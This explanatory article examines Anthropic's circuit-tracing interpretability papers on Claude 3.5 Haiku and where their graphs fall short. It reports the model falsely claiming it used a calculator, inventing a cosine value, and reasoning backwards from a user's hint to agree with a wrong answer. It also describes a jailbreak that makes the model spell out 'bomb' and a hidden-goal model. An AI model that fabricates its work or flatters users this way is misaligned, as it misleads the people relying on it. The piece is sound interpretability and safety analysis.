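# Anthropic's "Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model": Findings, Stated Limits and Outside Assessment

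## What did Anthropic publish, and how does its method trace a model's steps?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published on 27 March 2025, is a blog post about the internal workings of Claude, the company's family of language models. It summarises for general readers two long technical papers released the same day. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for following the intermediate steps a language model takes to arrive at its next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. Both papers have the same 27 authors, listed in a different order.

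The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a term that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field exists because developers design a model's training procedure but do not choose what the model learns. The blog post poses three questions about Claude. Which language, if any, does it use internally, given that it can write in dozens? Does it only pick the next word, or does it also prepare words further ahead? When it writes out its reasoning, do the steps match those that produced the answer? Asking the model is a poor way to find out, because its reply is more output that needs explaining.

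Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a much simpler question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which happened.

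### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In between, the text passes through a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention layers move information from one position to another. A set of weights called the attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the model takes information from. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position, using large collections of simple units called neurons.

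Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them, an arrangement known as superposition. Anthropic's researchers therefore work with features rather than individual neurons. A feature is a direction of activity inside the model, typically spread over many neurons, that often corresponds to a concept people can name, such as "Texas". Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it is present at a given token.

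### The replacement model

Features do not come labelled inside the model, and the researchers have to train a second network to find them. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the MLP layers of the original model while keeping only a few of its features active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of all later ones. In symbols, let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the true output of the MLP there. The feature activations are

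a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

where E(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU is a function that returns zero unless its input clears a threshold. The transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP output is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where D(k→ℓ) holds the learned weights with which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. Training pushes down the squared difference between y(ℓ) and ŷ(ℓ), summed over all layers, together with a penalty on active features. Without the penalty the transcoder could spread each concept over many features, and nothing would be gained over neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one behind the case studies, has 30 million features across all layers. On an average token about 235 of them are active.

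Ameisen and colleagues let each feature write to many layers, although training a separate transcoder for each layer would have been simpler. Models tend to amplify the same concept repeatedly from layer to layer, so a graph made from separate transcoders contains long chains of near-identical features. A feature that writes to many layers replaces such a chain with a single step. On a small 18-layer research model, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

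The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's reconstruction substituted for the MLP's output at every layer. Small errors at one layer feed into the next, and the replacement model's output often differs from the original's. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in about half of the test prompts.

That is too imprecise for studying a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream between layers. They then fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the recorded values. At each layer and token position, they also add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The local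 replacement model then exactly matches the original on that prompt, in both its internal activations and its final output.

The match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLP well. Even a transcoder that output only zeros would achieve it, because the added difference would then equal the whole MLP output. A small difference would not be enough evidence either, because two functions can agree at one point and differ elsewhere. For example, x² and 2x both equal 4 at x = 2, but at x = 3 they equal 9 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues draw a similar comparison, using an approximation that fits a curve near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

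The cross-layer design also carries the risk that the replacement model may reach the original's answer by different steps. When a prompt asks which country goes with Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other across successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder shows no such exchange. If the original model does work that way, the cross-layer version reaches the right answer by a different route. The researchers use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model follows the original's steps, rather than only matching its outputs. To measure it, they have to disturb both models and compare what happens.

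### The attribution graph

The researchers use the local replacement model to compute an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt and one output token. The prompt's tokens are at the bottom, the candidate next tokens are at the top, and the active features are in between. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP output that the transcoder did not reproduce. An error node can influence the features above it, but the researchers cannot interpret it or trace it further back.

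An edge from a source s to a target t measures how much the source directly adds to the target's input:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature. The weight w(s→t) is the sum of the contributions from all routes between where s writes and where t reads that avoid other MLP layers. Because the attention patterns are frozen, each route multiplies its input by fixed numbers, and the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

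As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A feature for the word "state", with activation 2 and weight 0.3, adds 0.6, and an error node subtracts 0.1, so the "Texas" feature receives 2.5 in total. If its threshold is 1, it becomes active with a value of 2.5, four fifths of which came from "Dallas".

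In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied the same algorithm to openly available models. They note that it gives exact values for direct effects as long as the attention patterns and the rescaling are held fixed. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, an attribution graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last word of the prompt, but not why the attention layers moved it there.

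Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the algorithm then prunes the graph. For each node, it converts the sizes of the incoming edges into shares that sum to 1. In the invented example, "Dallas" supplies 2.0 of a total of 2.7 (ignoring the sign of the error node's contribution), a share of 0.74. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If the "Texas" feature supplies half the input of a feature that promotes "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.37. A node's influence on the answer is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of that influence, then thins out the edges between them. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

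The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes, which researchers label and group by hand. A researcher looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and at the tokens it promotes, gives it a label, and merges related features into one box, called a supernode. In the Dallas graph, the "capital" supernode includes four features that respond most strongly to the English word itself, and another that also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The "Texas" supernode contains features for quite different Texan subjects, including the state's law and government. One feature in the "say Austin" supernode is active on texts about landmarks in central Texas; Lindsey and colleagues placed it there because the token it promotes most is "Austin". These are judgement calls, and although Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, no method they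 tested covered all the groupings they needed.

The graph for the Dallas prompt has two branches that meet. "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate the "Texas" supernode. Separately, "capital" features activate a supernode that promotes the names of capital cities in general. Both branches then raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through the "say Austin" supernode. The graph therefore contains the two steps a person would take, but it also has a shortcut edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

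### Interventions

All of this describes the local replacement model, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues test it by raising, suppressing or swapping features inside the original model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. They fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any of these effects, which guards against choosing them to fit the results.

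Without interference, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. The researchers then suppressed the "Dallas" features by setting them to minus two times their original activation. The "Texas" and "say Austin" features became inactive, while the remaining groups kept at least 88% of their activity. The model now favoured other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. This matches the graph's prediction, because the branch that promotes capital cities still worked but nothing specified the state. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened the features that promote capital cities and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

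Swapping features provides more persuasive evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with features from four other prompts.

| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Model's top answer | Probability |
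|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

If the model had only stored the sentence about Dallas as a whole, exchanging one group of features would not be expected to produce five correct capitals. The original model must contain a step that takes a place as input and helps determine its capital, and the "Texas" features must feed into that step. The last three swaps needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt activates.

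Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is built into the method, however. The researchers also keep the attention patterns fixed during interventions, so a direct effect, such as the drop in "Texas" when they suppress "Dallas", follows almost automatically from the same weights that produced the edge in the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The indirect effects, and above all the words the model outputs, are the real test, and the Dallas graph did well on both.

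The strength of the interventions limits what they can show about the shortcut. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the researchers push it well below zero. In the California swap, the "Dallas" features stayed almost fully active, yet all answers other than "Sacramento" had a combined probability of only 3%. But the strong push against "Texas" also silenced the "say Austin" features, which the shortcut leads to, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. Anthropic's blog post for general readers is less careful on this point than the paper. It says the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" and leaves out the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that two-step reasoning exists alongside shortcut reasoning,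 a more modest claim that their graph supports.

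## What did the experiments show about planning, languages and honest explanations?

The Dallas prompt is the simplest of Lindsey and colleagues' ten case studies. Four others address the blog post's questions about planning, language and explanation. The remaining five cover medical diagnosis, how the model tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones, refusals of harmful requests, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse), and a version of the model trained to pursue a hidden goal.

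### Planning a rhyme

For the poetry study, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model, picking the most likely token at every step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this line, looking for a rhyming word only at the end, or planned it, choosing a candidate for the last word before starting the line and writing towards it. Because developers train language models to predict one token at a time, the researchers expected improvisation.

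The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Features for the rhyming sound are active at the end of the first line. They activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line-break token, before the model has written any of the second line. These features then feed into others that promote "rabbit" as the last word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads about rabbits or habits.

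The researchers then changed the features at the line break in the original model and measured the effect in two ways. In one test they supplied the second line as far as "starving" and recorded the most likely endings. In the other they had the model write the whole second line 500 times for each change and counted how often each final word appeared.

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings after "like a starving" | Final words when the model writes the whole line |
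|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both, add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Replace the "it" sound with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

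The features at the line break clearly affect the last word. When most of the line was already written, suppressing "rabbit" made the model switch to "habit". When the model wrote the whole line, suppression also nearly eliminated "rabbit", but "habit" endings became rarer too, and more lines ended in "it" (as in "he quickly nabbed it"). Anthropic's blog post mentions only the switch to "habit".

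The researchers also tried the "green" intervention at each token in turn, and it changed the ending only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at that token, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have had much effect. Adding "green" elsewhere also failed to change the ending, which is more informative, but this comparison covers only one poem.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether candidate rhymes affect the words before them, since a model could have a few rhymes ready from the line break onwards and still improvise everything in between. They traced the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that the same "rabbit" features contribute to it, through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". They then supplied only "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit". The model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving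 rabbit". It dropped the comparison as well as the word "rabbit", which is hard to explain if it chooses the last word only when it gets there.

The researchers tested whether this works beyond the carrot couplet by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model's line ended in the added word in 70% of cases, even where this ruined the rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model had originally written a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In one printed sample, adding "rabbit" produced a line about a "timid hare", so the feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

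The researchers call this planning because the model represents several possible endings at once, and changing their relative strength changes the line it writes. That is a reasonable use of the word. But the tests on 25 poems show what happens when researchers inject a word at the line break, and give little evidence of how often the model plans one unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the rest or the model does not always plan, and their data cannot show which. The blog post omits this and says simply that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

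Later tests on openly available models gave mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme by steering rhyme features in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that rhyme information emerges at the line break as models get larger. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin found no plan at the line break in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

### Shared concepts across languages

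Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate machinery for each language or does much of the work in a form common to all of them. They gave it the same prompt in English, French and Chinese. It completed "The opposite of 'small' is" with "large", the French version with "grand", and the Chinese version with the word for "big".

The three graphs have the same basic structure. Features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, all of which respond to text in many languages. Other features detect the prompt's language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and help select the word in that language.

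How much the languages share depends on how one counts. The researchers identified 27 features in the multilingual groups, of which 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Most of these features are active whichever language the prompt is in, but the ones that matter most vary considerably between languages.

To test the outline, the researchers replaced one part of the computation at a time. They changed the operation from finding an opposite to finding a synonym, the concept from "small" to "hot", and the language from that of the prompt to another.

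| Replacement | Strength of the new features | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite → synonym | 6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Small → hot | 1.5× | "cold" | "froid" (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language → another language | 6× | Chinese for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

The researchers took the synonym and "hot" features from English prompts. When they inserted these features into the French and Chinese prompts, the model still answered in French and Chinese. If each language had separate machinery, features from an English prompt should not have worked in the French and Chinese ones.

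The synonym swap required six times the activation those features have in a real synonym prompt, a level the researchers call unnatural, though the answer began to change at around four times in all three languages. The swap from "small" to "hot" required only 1.5 times, so it is probably closer to what the model normally does. The step from "small" to "large" also depends partly on where the model directs its attention, which these graphs do not explain. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later traced that attention step for the French prompt in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

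Three more prompts, about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, gave similar results. A small set of features active in all three languages made up 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes in each graph, but 10% to 58% of the paths ran through them.

These are still only a few short questions, so the researchers also ran a broader test. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer they calculated

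overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in at least one version

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 400 features in some layer, and that 100 of these are the same. Together they activate 700 different features, so the overlap is 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.14. Because any two texts share some features, the researchers compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

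Overlap was low in the first and last layers, where a model handles the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than Anthropic's smaller 18-layer research model. The difference was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet, and smaller for English–French. The blog post reports that the larger model shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features, but doesn't mention that the gap depends on the pair of languages. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to share more representations between languages. That is plausible, but a comparison of two models, each with its own transcoder, is weak evidence of a trend.

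English still has a special position. The multilingual features for "large" often act more strongly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, while answers in other languages depend more on language-specific features. The features that detect an English quotation mark promote the English word indirectly, by suppressing other features that would have held it back. Earlier studies had disagreed over whether models work internally in English or in something more neutral. Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position, in which the concepts are multilingual and English is the default output.

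The blog post leaves out the special role of English and describes the finding as evidence of "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" It also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. Shared features would make that easier, but the experiments didn't test it, since none of them involved teaching the model anything.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers with the model's own account of how it does so. They gave it the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly answers with 95. To find out what each feature active on the equals sign does, they measured its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that is active whenever the second number ends in 9, for example, appears as regular stripes.

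The graph contains several parallel paths. A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. A precise path handles only the last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Another path has intermediate precision, and all of the paths contribute to the output.

The middle step in each path is what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which is active for a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The need for such a step follows from the threshold that a feature's total input has to clear. Let f(a, b) be that total when the model adds a and b, with one contribution from each number. Then

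f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, and at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. No feature can therefore recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

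When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down, but the rough path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98. It looks as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues note this mismatch and warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The separation of the two paths is better supported, since suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit path.

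The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model has done more than memorize answers to written sums.

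The researchers also asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it partly fits the graph, because the model combines 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the total instead of a carried 1. The researchers recomputed the graph for the conversation that included this question and found the same features behind the answer.

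The researchers think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do arithmetic through whatever internal steps gave correct answers. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match those steps. The reply is therefore better described as a plausible account of addition in general than as a report on this calculation, and the mismatch doesn't have to mean that the model was hiding anything.

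### Written reasoning and a user's hint

The model explained how it had added 36 and 59 after it gave its answer. Models also write out reasoning before they answer, and users may take this "chain of thought" as a record of how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is separate from mechanistic faithfulness. Lindsey and colleagues compared three prompts that each led the model to write an 8 at a crucial step, for different reasons. They chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and they describe the setting as somewhat artificial.

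In one prompt, a user asked for 5 times the square root of 0.64, rounded down to a whole number, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the square root is 0.8 and the answer is 4. In the graph, features for "64" and for taking a square root lead to a feature for the square root of 64, which promotes "8". The written step matches the computation, so this chain of thought is faithful at that point.

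Another prompt asked for 5 times the cosine of 23423, again rounded down, with no hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no calculator and no direct way to work out this cosine. It wrote that it had used a calculator, gave the cosine as −0.8939 and concluded that the answer was −5. The correct cosine is about 0.755. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, meaning that the model makes up an answer without regard for the truth. They add that their method might have missed some computation, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines. The blog post says only that there was "no evidence at all" of the calculation.

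In the remaining prompt, the user asked about the same cosine but claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine is about 0.8, that 5 times 0.8 is 4, and that the user was right. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer. Features for "4" and for dividing by 5 lead to a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which promotes "8". The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented the steps in the usual order. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

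Interventions supported this account. Without intervention, the model gave "8" a 67% probability of being the next token after "0.". Suppressing any one of the five groups of features in the graph made a different token the most likely. The graph does not explain why the model attends to the user's hint, because it was built with attention held fixed.

A further test required no access to the model's internals. The researchers changed the user's claimed answer to 1, 2 and 3 in both prompts that contained a hint. For the square root, the model gave 0.8 and 4 each time and told the user that their answer was wrong, although in two cases it first said that its original calculation had been incorrect. For the cosine, it wrote 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the values needed to confirm each claim. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because it shows directly that the supposed calculation followed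 the hint. When the user claimed 3, the model's final answer happened to be correct, since 5 times 0.755 is about 3.8, so checking only that answer would not have revealed the problem.

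## How much of the model's computation do the graphs miss?

The experiments on rhymes, languages and arithmetic are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They treat each case study as evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, and they acknowledge that the limits of their tools biased their choice of examples.

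The researchers also describe where the graphs tend to be uninformative. Each graph explains a single output token, so it is little help when a model reasons over several paragraphs. They had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. Errors build up over long chains of internal steps, and the transcoder may have no feature for some concepts in prompts with obscure names or odd wording.

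### Measures of accuracy

The one-quarter estimate depends on the researchers' own judgment of what counts as satisfying. Ameisen and colleagues provide more formal measures, but several come from the 18-layer research model rather than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the case studies.

| Measure | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7%, with 235 active features per token |
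| Reconstruction error | 18-layer model | about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token |
| Same most likely next token | 18-layer model, filtered prompts | 50% |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect | 20 prompts | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity of the two models' responses, one layer after a change | 18-layer model | about 0.8 |

Reconstruction error is the gap between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output, relative to the size of the true output. It was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly twice the small model's error, even though Haiku's transcoder used more than twice as many features per token. The measure compares only outputs, not the steps that produce them, so it doesn't show how much of the computation the researchers understood.

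The 50% figure comes from a hard test. To exclude trivial tokens, the researchers kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. They also tested the replacement model on its own, while the graphs come from the local replacement model, which has its errors added back. The figure therefore doesn't imply that half of the graphs are wrong.

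Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to assess how much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt. It is stricter because losses multiply along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence is traceable through both. One graph from the 18-layer model, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (answered with "telephone"), scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

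Pruning the graphs removes more of the computation. In a graph for an invented acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default setting keeps. The simplified diagrams in the papers, with a handful of labelled boxes, contain even less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

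The last two rows of the table concern what happens when researchers disturb the model. For the correlation, they switched off each feature in the graphs and checked whether the features with the most influence in the graphs also had the largest real effects. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, so 0.72 is a fairly good result. But the comparison ignored the sign of each effect, so a feature that raised another's activity could have counted as agreeing with a graph that showed it lowering that activity.

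For the cosine measure, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how activity shifted in later layers. A cosine of 1 means the two shifts point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. If the shifts are equally large, a cosine of 0.8 means their squared difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared size of either shift. The error the researchers report one layer after the change is also roughly 0.4. The two models diverged much more over further layers.

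Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but their responses to changes matched the original model's slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee a more faithful account of the model's steps. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the original model rescales its activity after a change and the local replacement model does not.

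### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it leaves out the interesting part, why the model attended to that word, because the method takes attention as given.

When the model is given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on option B but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

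Freezing attention can also reverse the result of an experiment. In the jailbreak study, the prompt made the model spell out "bomb" from the first letters of other words. The model began to comply, then refused in its next sentence, which started with "However". The graph suggested that features marking the start of a sentence helped produce the "However". When Lindsey and colleagues switched these features off with attention frozen, the model mostly refused without the "However". When they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying. They concluded that the key mechanism runs through attention and does not appear in their graphs.

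Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled letters and erratic capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The features behind the refusal were visible at the end of the prompt, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind, although people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write this way.

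The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to say which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, because it has no information about anyone of that name, but it answers the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues found that "can't answer" features are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them. The answer about Jordan therefore depends partly on the "can't answer" features being inactive, or nearly so. The researchers found these features by comparing the two prompts. Without such a pair, they would have had to guess which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine. This makes it particularly hard to explain why a model failed to refuse a request.

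Features are also often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A general feature can also stay inactive on cases that narrower features cover, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Two graphs may therefore contain different features that do the same job, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another.

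The researchers deal with this by merging related features into supernodes by hand, which is slow and probably loses information. The labels can also be wrong. In the addition study, they first took a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5, because that fitted the texts on which it was active. They could correct the mistake because they had measured the feature on all 10,000 sums. A feature labelled "harmful request" can't be tested on every possible case, so a mistake in its label would be much harder to notice.

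### What an intervention can confirm

Interventions on the original model are the main safeguard against these problems, but how much they can confirm depends on the layers involved. The researchers choose a layer, calculate what the MLP outputs up to that layer would be with the altered features, and hold the outputs at those values, so only later layers respond freely. This avoids counting a feature's effect twice when it writes to several layers.

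In the earlier invented example for the Dallas graph, "Dallas" had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "Texas", whose total input was 2.5. Setting "Dallas" to −8 changes its contribution from 2 to −4, so the input to "Texas" falls to −3.5, far below its threshold. If the range of fixed layers ends at the layer where the "Texas" feature reads its input, the original model must give the same result, because it applies the same weights with attention frozen.

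Indirect effects, such as the weakening of "say Austin", can differ from the graph's predictions. The original model may have other mechanisms that outweigh the one in the graph, or the step may exist only in the replacement model. According to the graph in the Michael Jordan study, activating the "unknown name" features would make the model decline to answer, but activating them more and more strongly disrupted the model before it produced a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that failures like this were uncommon in their case studies.

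In principle, a graph predicts how each feature at each layer affects every other, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested these predictions only much more coarsely. They usually alter a whole supernode, try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect.

### The blog post and the papers

Anthropic's blog post has a paragraph on limitations. Judged against the two papers, the post describes the kinds of problem accurately but gives little idea of how large they are.

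| Subject | Blog post | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with satisfying insight | No figure | About a quarter |
| Computation captured | "a fraction", even on short prompts | "a small fraction" of mechanisms, even in successful cases |
| Accuracy of the replacement model | No figure | Same next token on half of the filtered prompts (18-layer model) |
| Artefacts of the method | Possible | Mismatch with the original grows from layer to layer |
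| Human effort | A few hours for prompts of tens of words | One to two hours for the overall picture, plus validation |
| Planning in poems | Claude plans ahead | Features for planned words in about half of the poems |
| The invented cosine calculation | "no evidence at all" that it took place | No evidence in the graph, but unseen computation remains possible |
| Late refusal in the jailbreak | The model first had to finish a grammatical sentence | The key mechanism runs through attention, outside the graphs |

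The blog post's most important omission is that the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The post does say that each graph is partial, but its phrase "a fraction" could mean nine tenths. On human effort, the post is if anything more cautious than the paper, in which Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained eye can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes.

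The line about the cosine matters because it is a kind of accusation against the model. The model's claim to have used a calculator was false, but that doesn't settle whether it did any relevant computation. Finding no trace of such computation is weaker evidence when the method is known to miss a good deal. The blog post could have included the paper's qualification in half a sentence.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence of safety

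The same reasoning applies to safety checks, a main reason Anthropic gives for doing this research. In the blog post, the company calls the motivated-reasoning experiment a proof of concept for "flagging concerning mechanisms in models". Lindsey and colleagues agree that the method can sometimes catch a problem, but warn of "a very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that matters. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a search that found no problems would justify only "a very modest update" against the possibility that the model is dangerous.

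A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous before the search, and s the chance that the search finds a real problem. Assuming no false alarms, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

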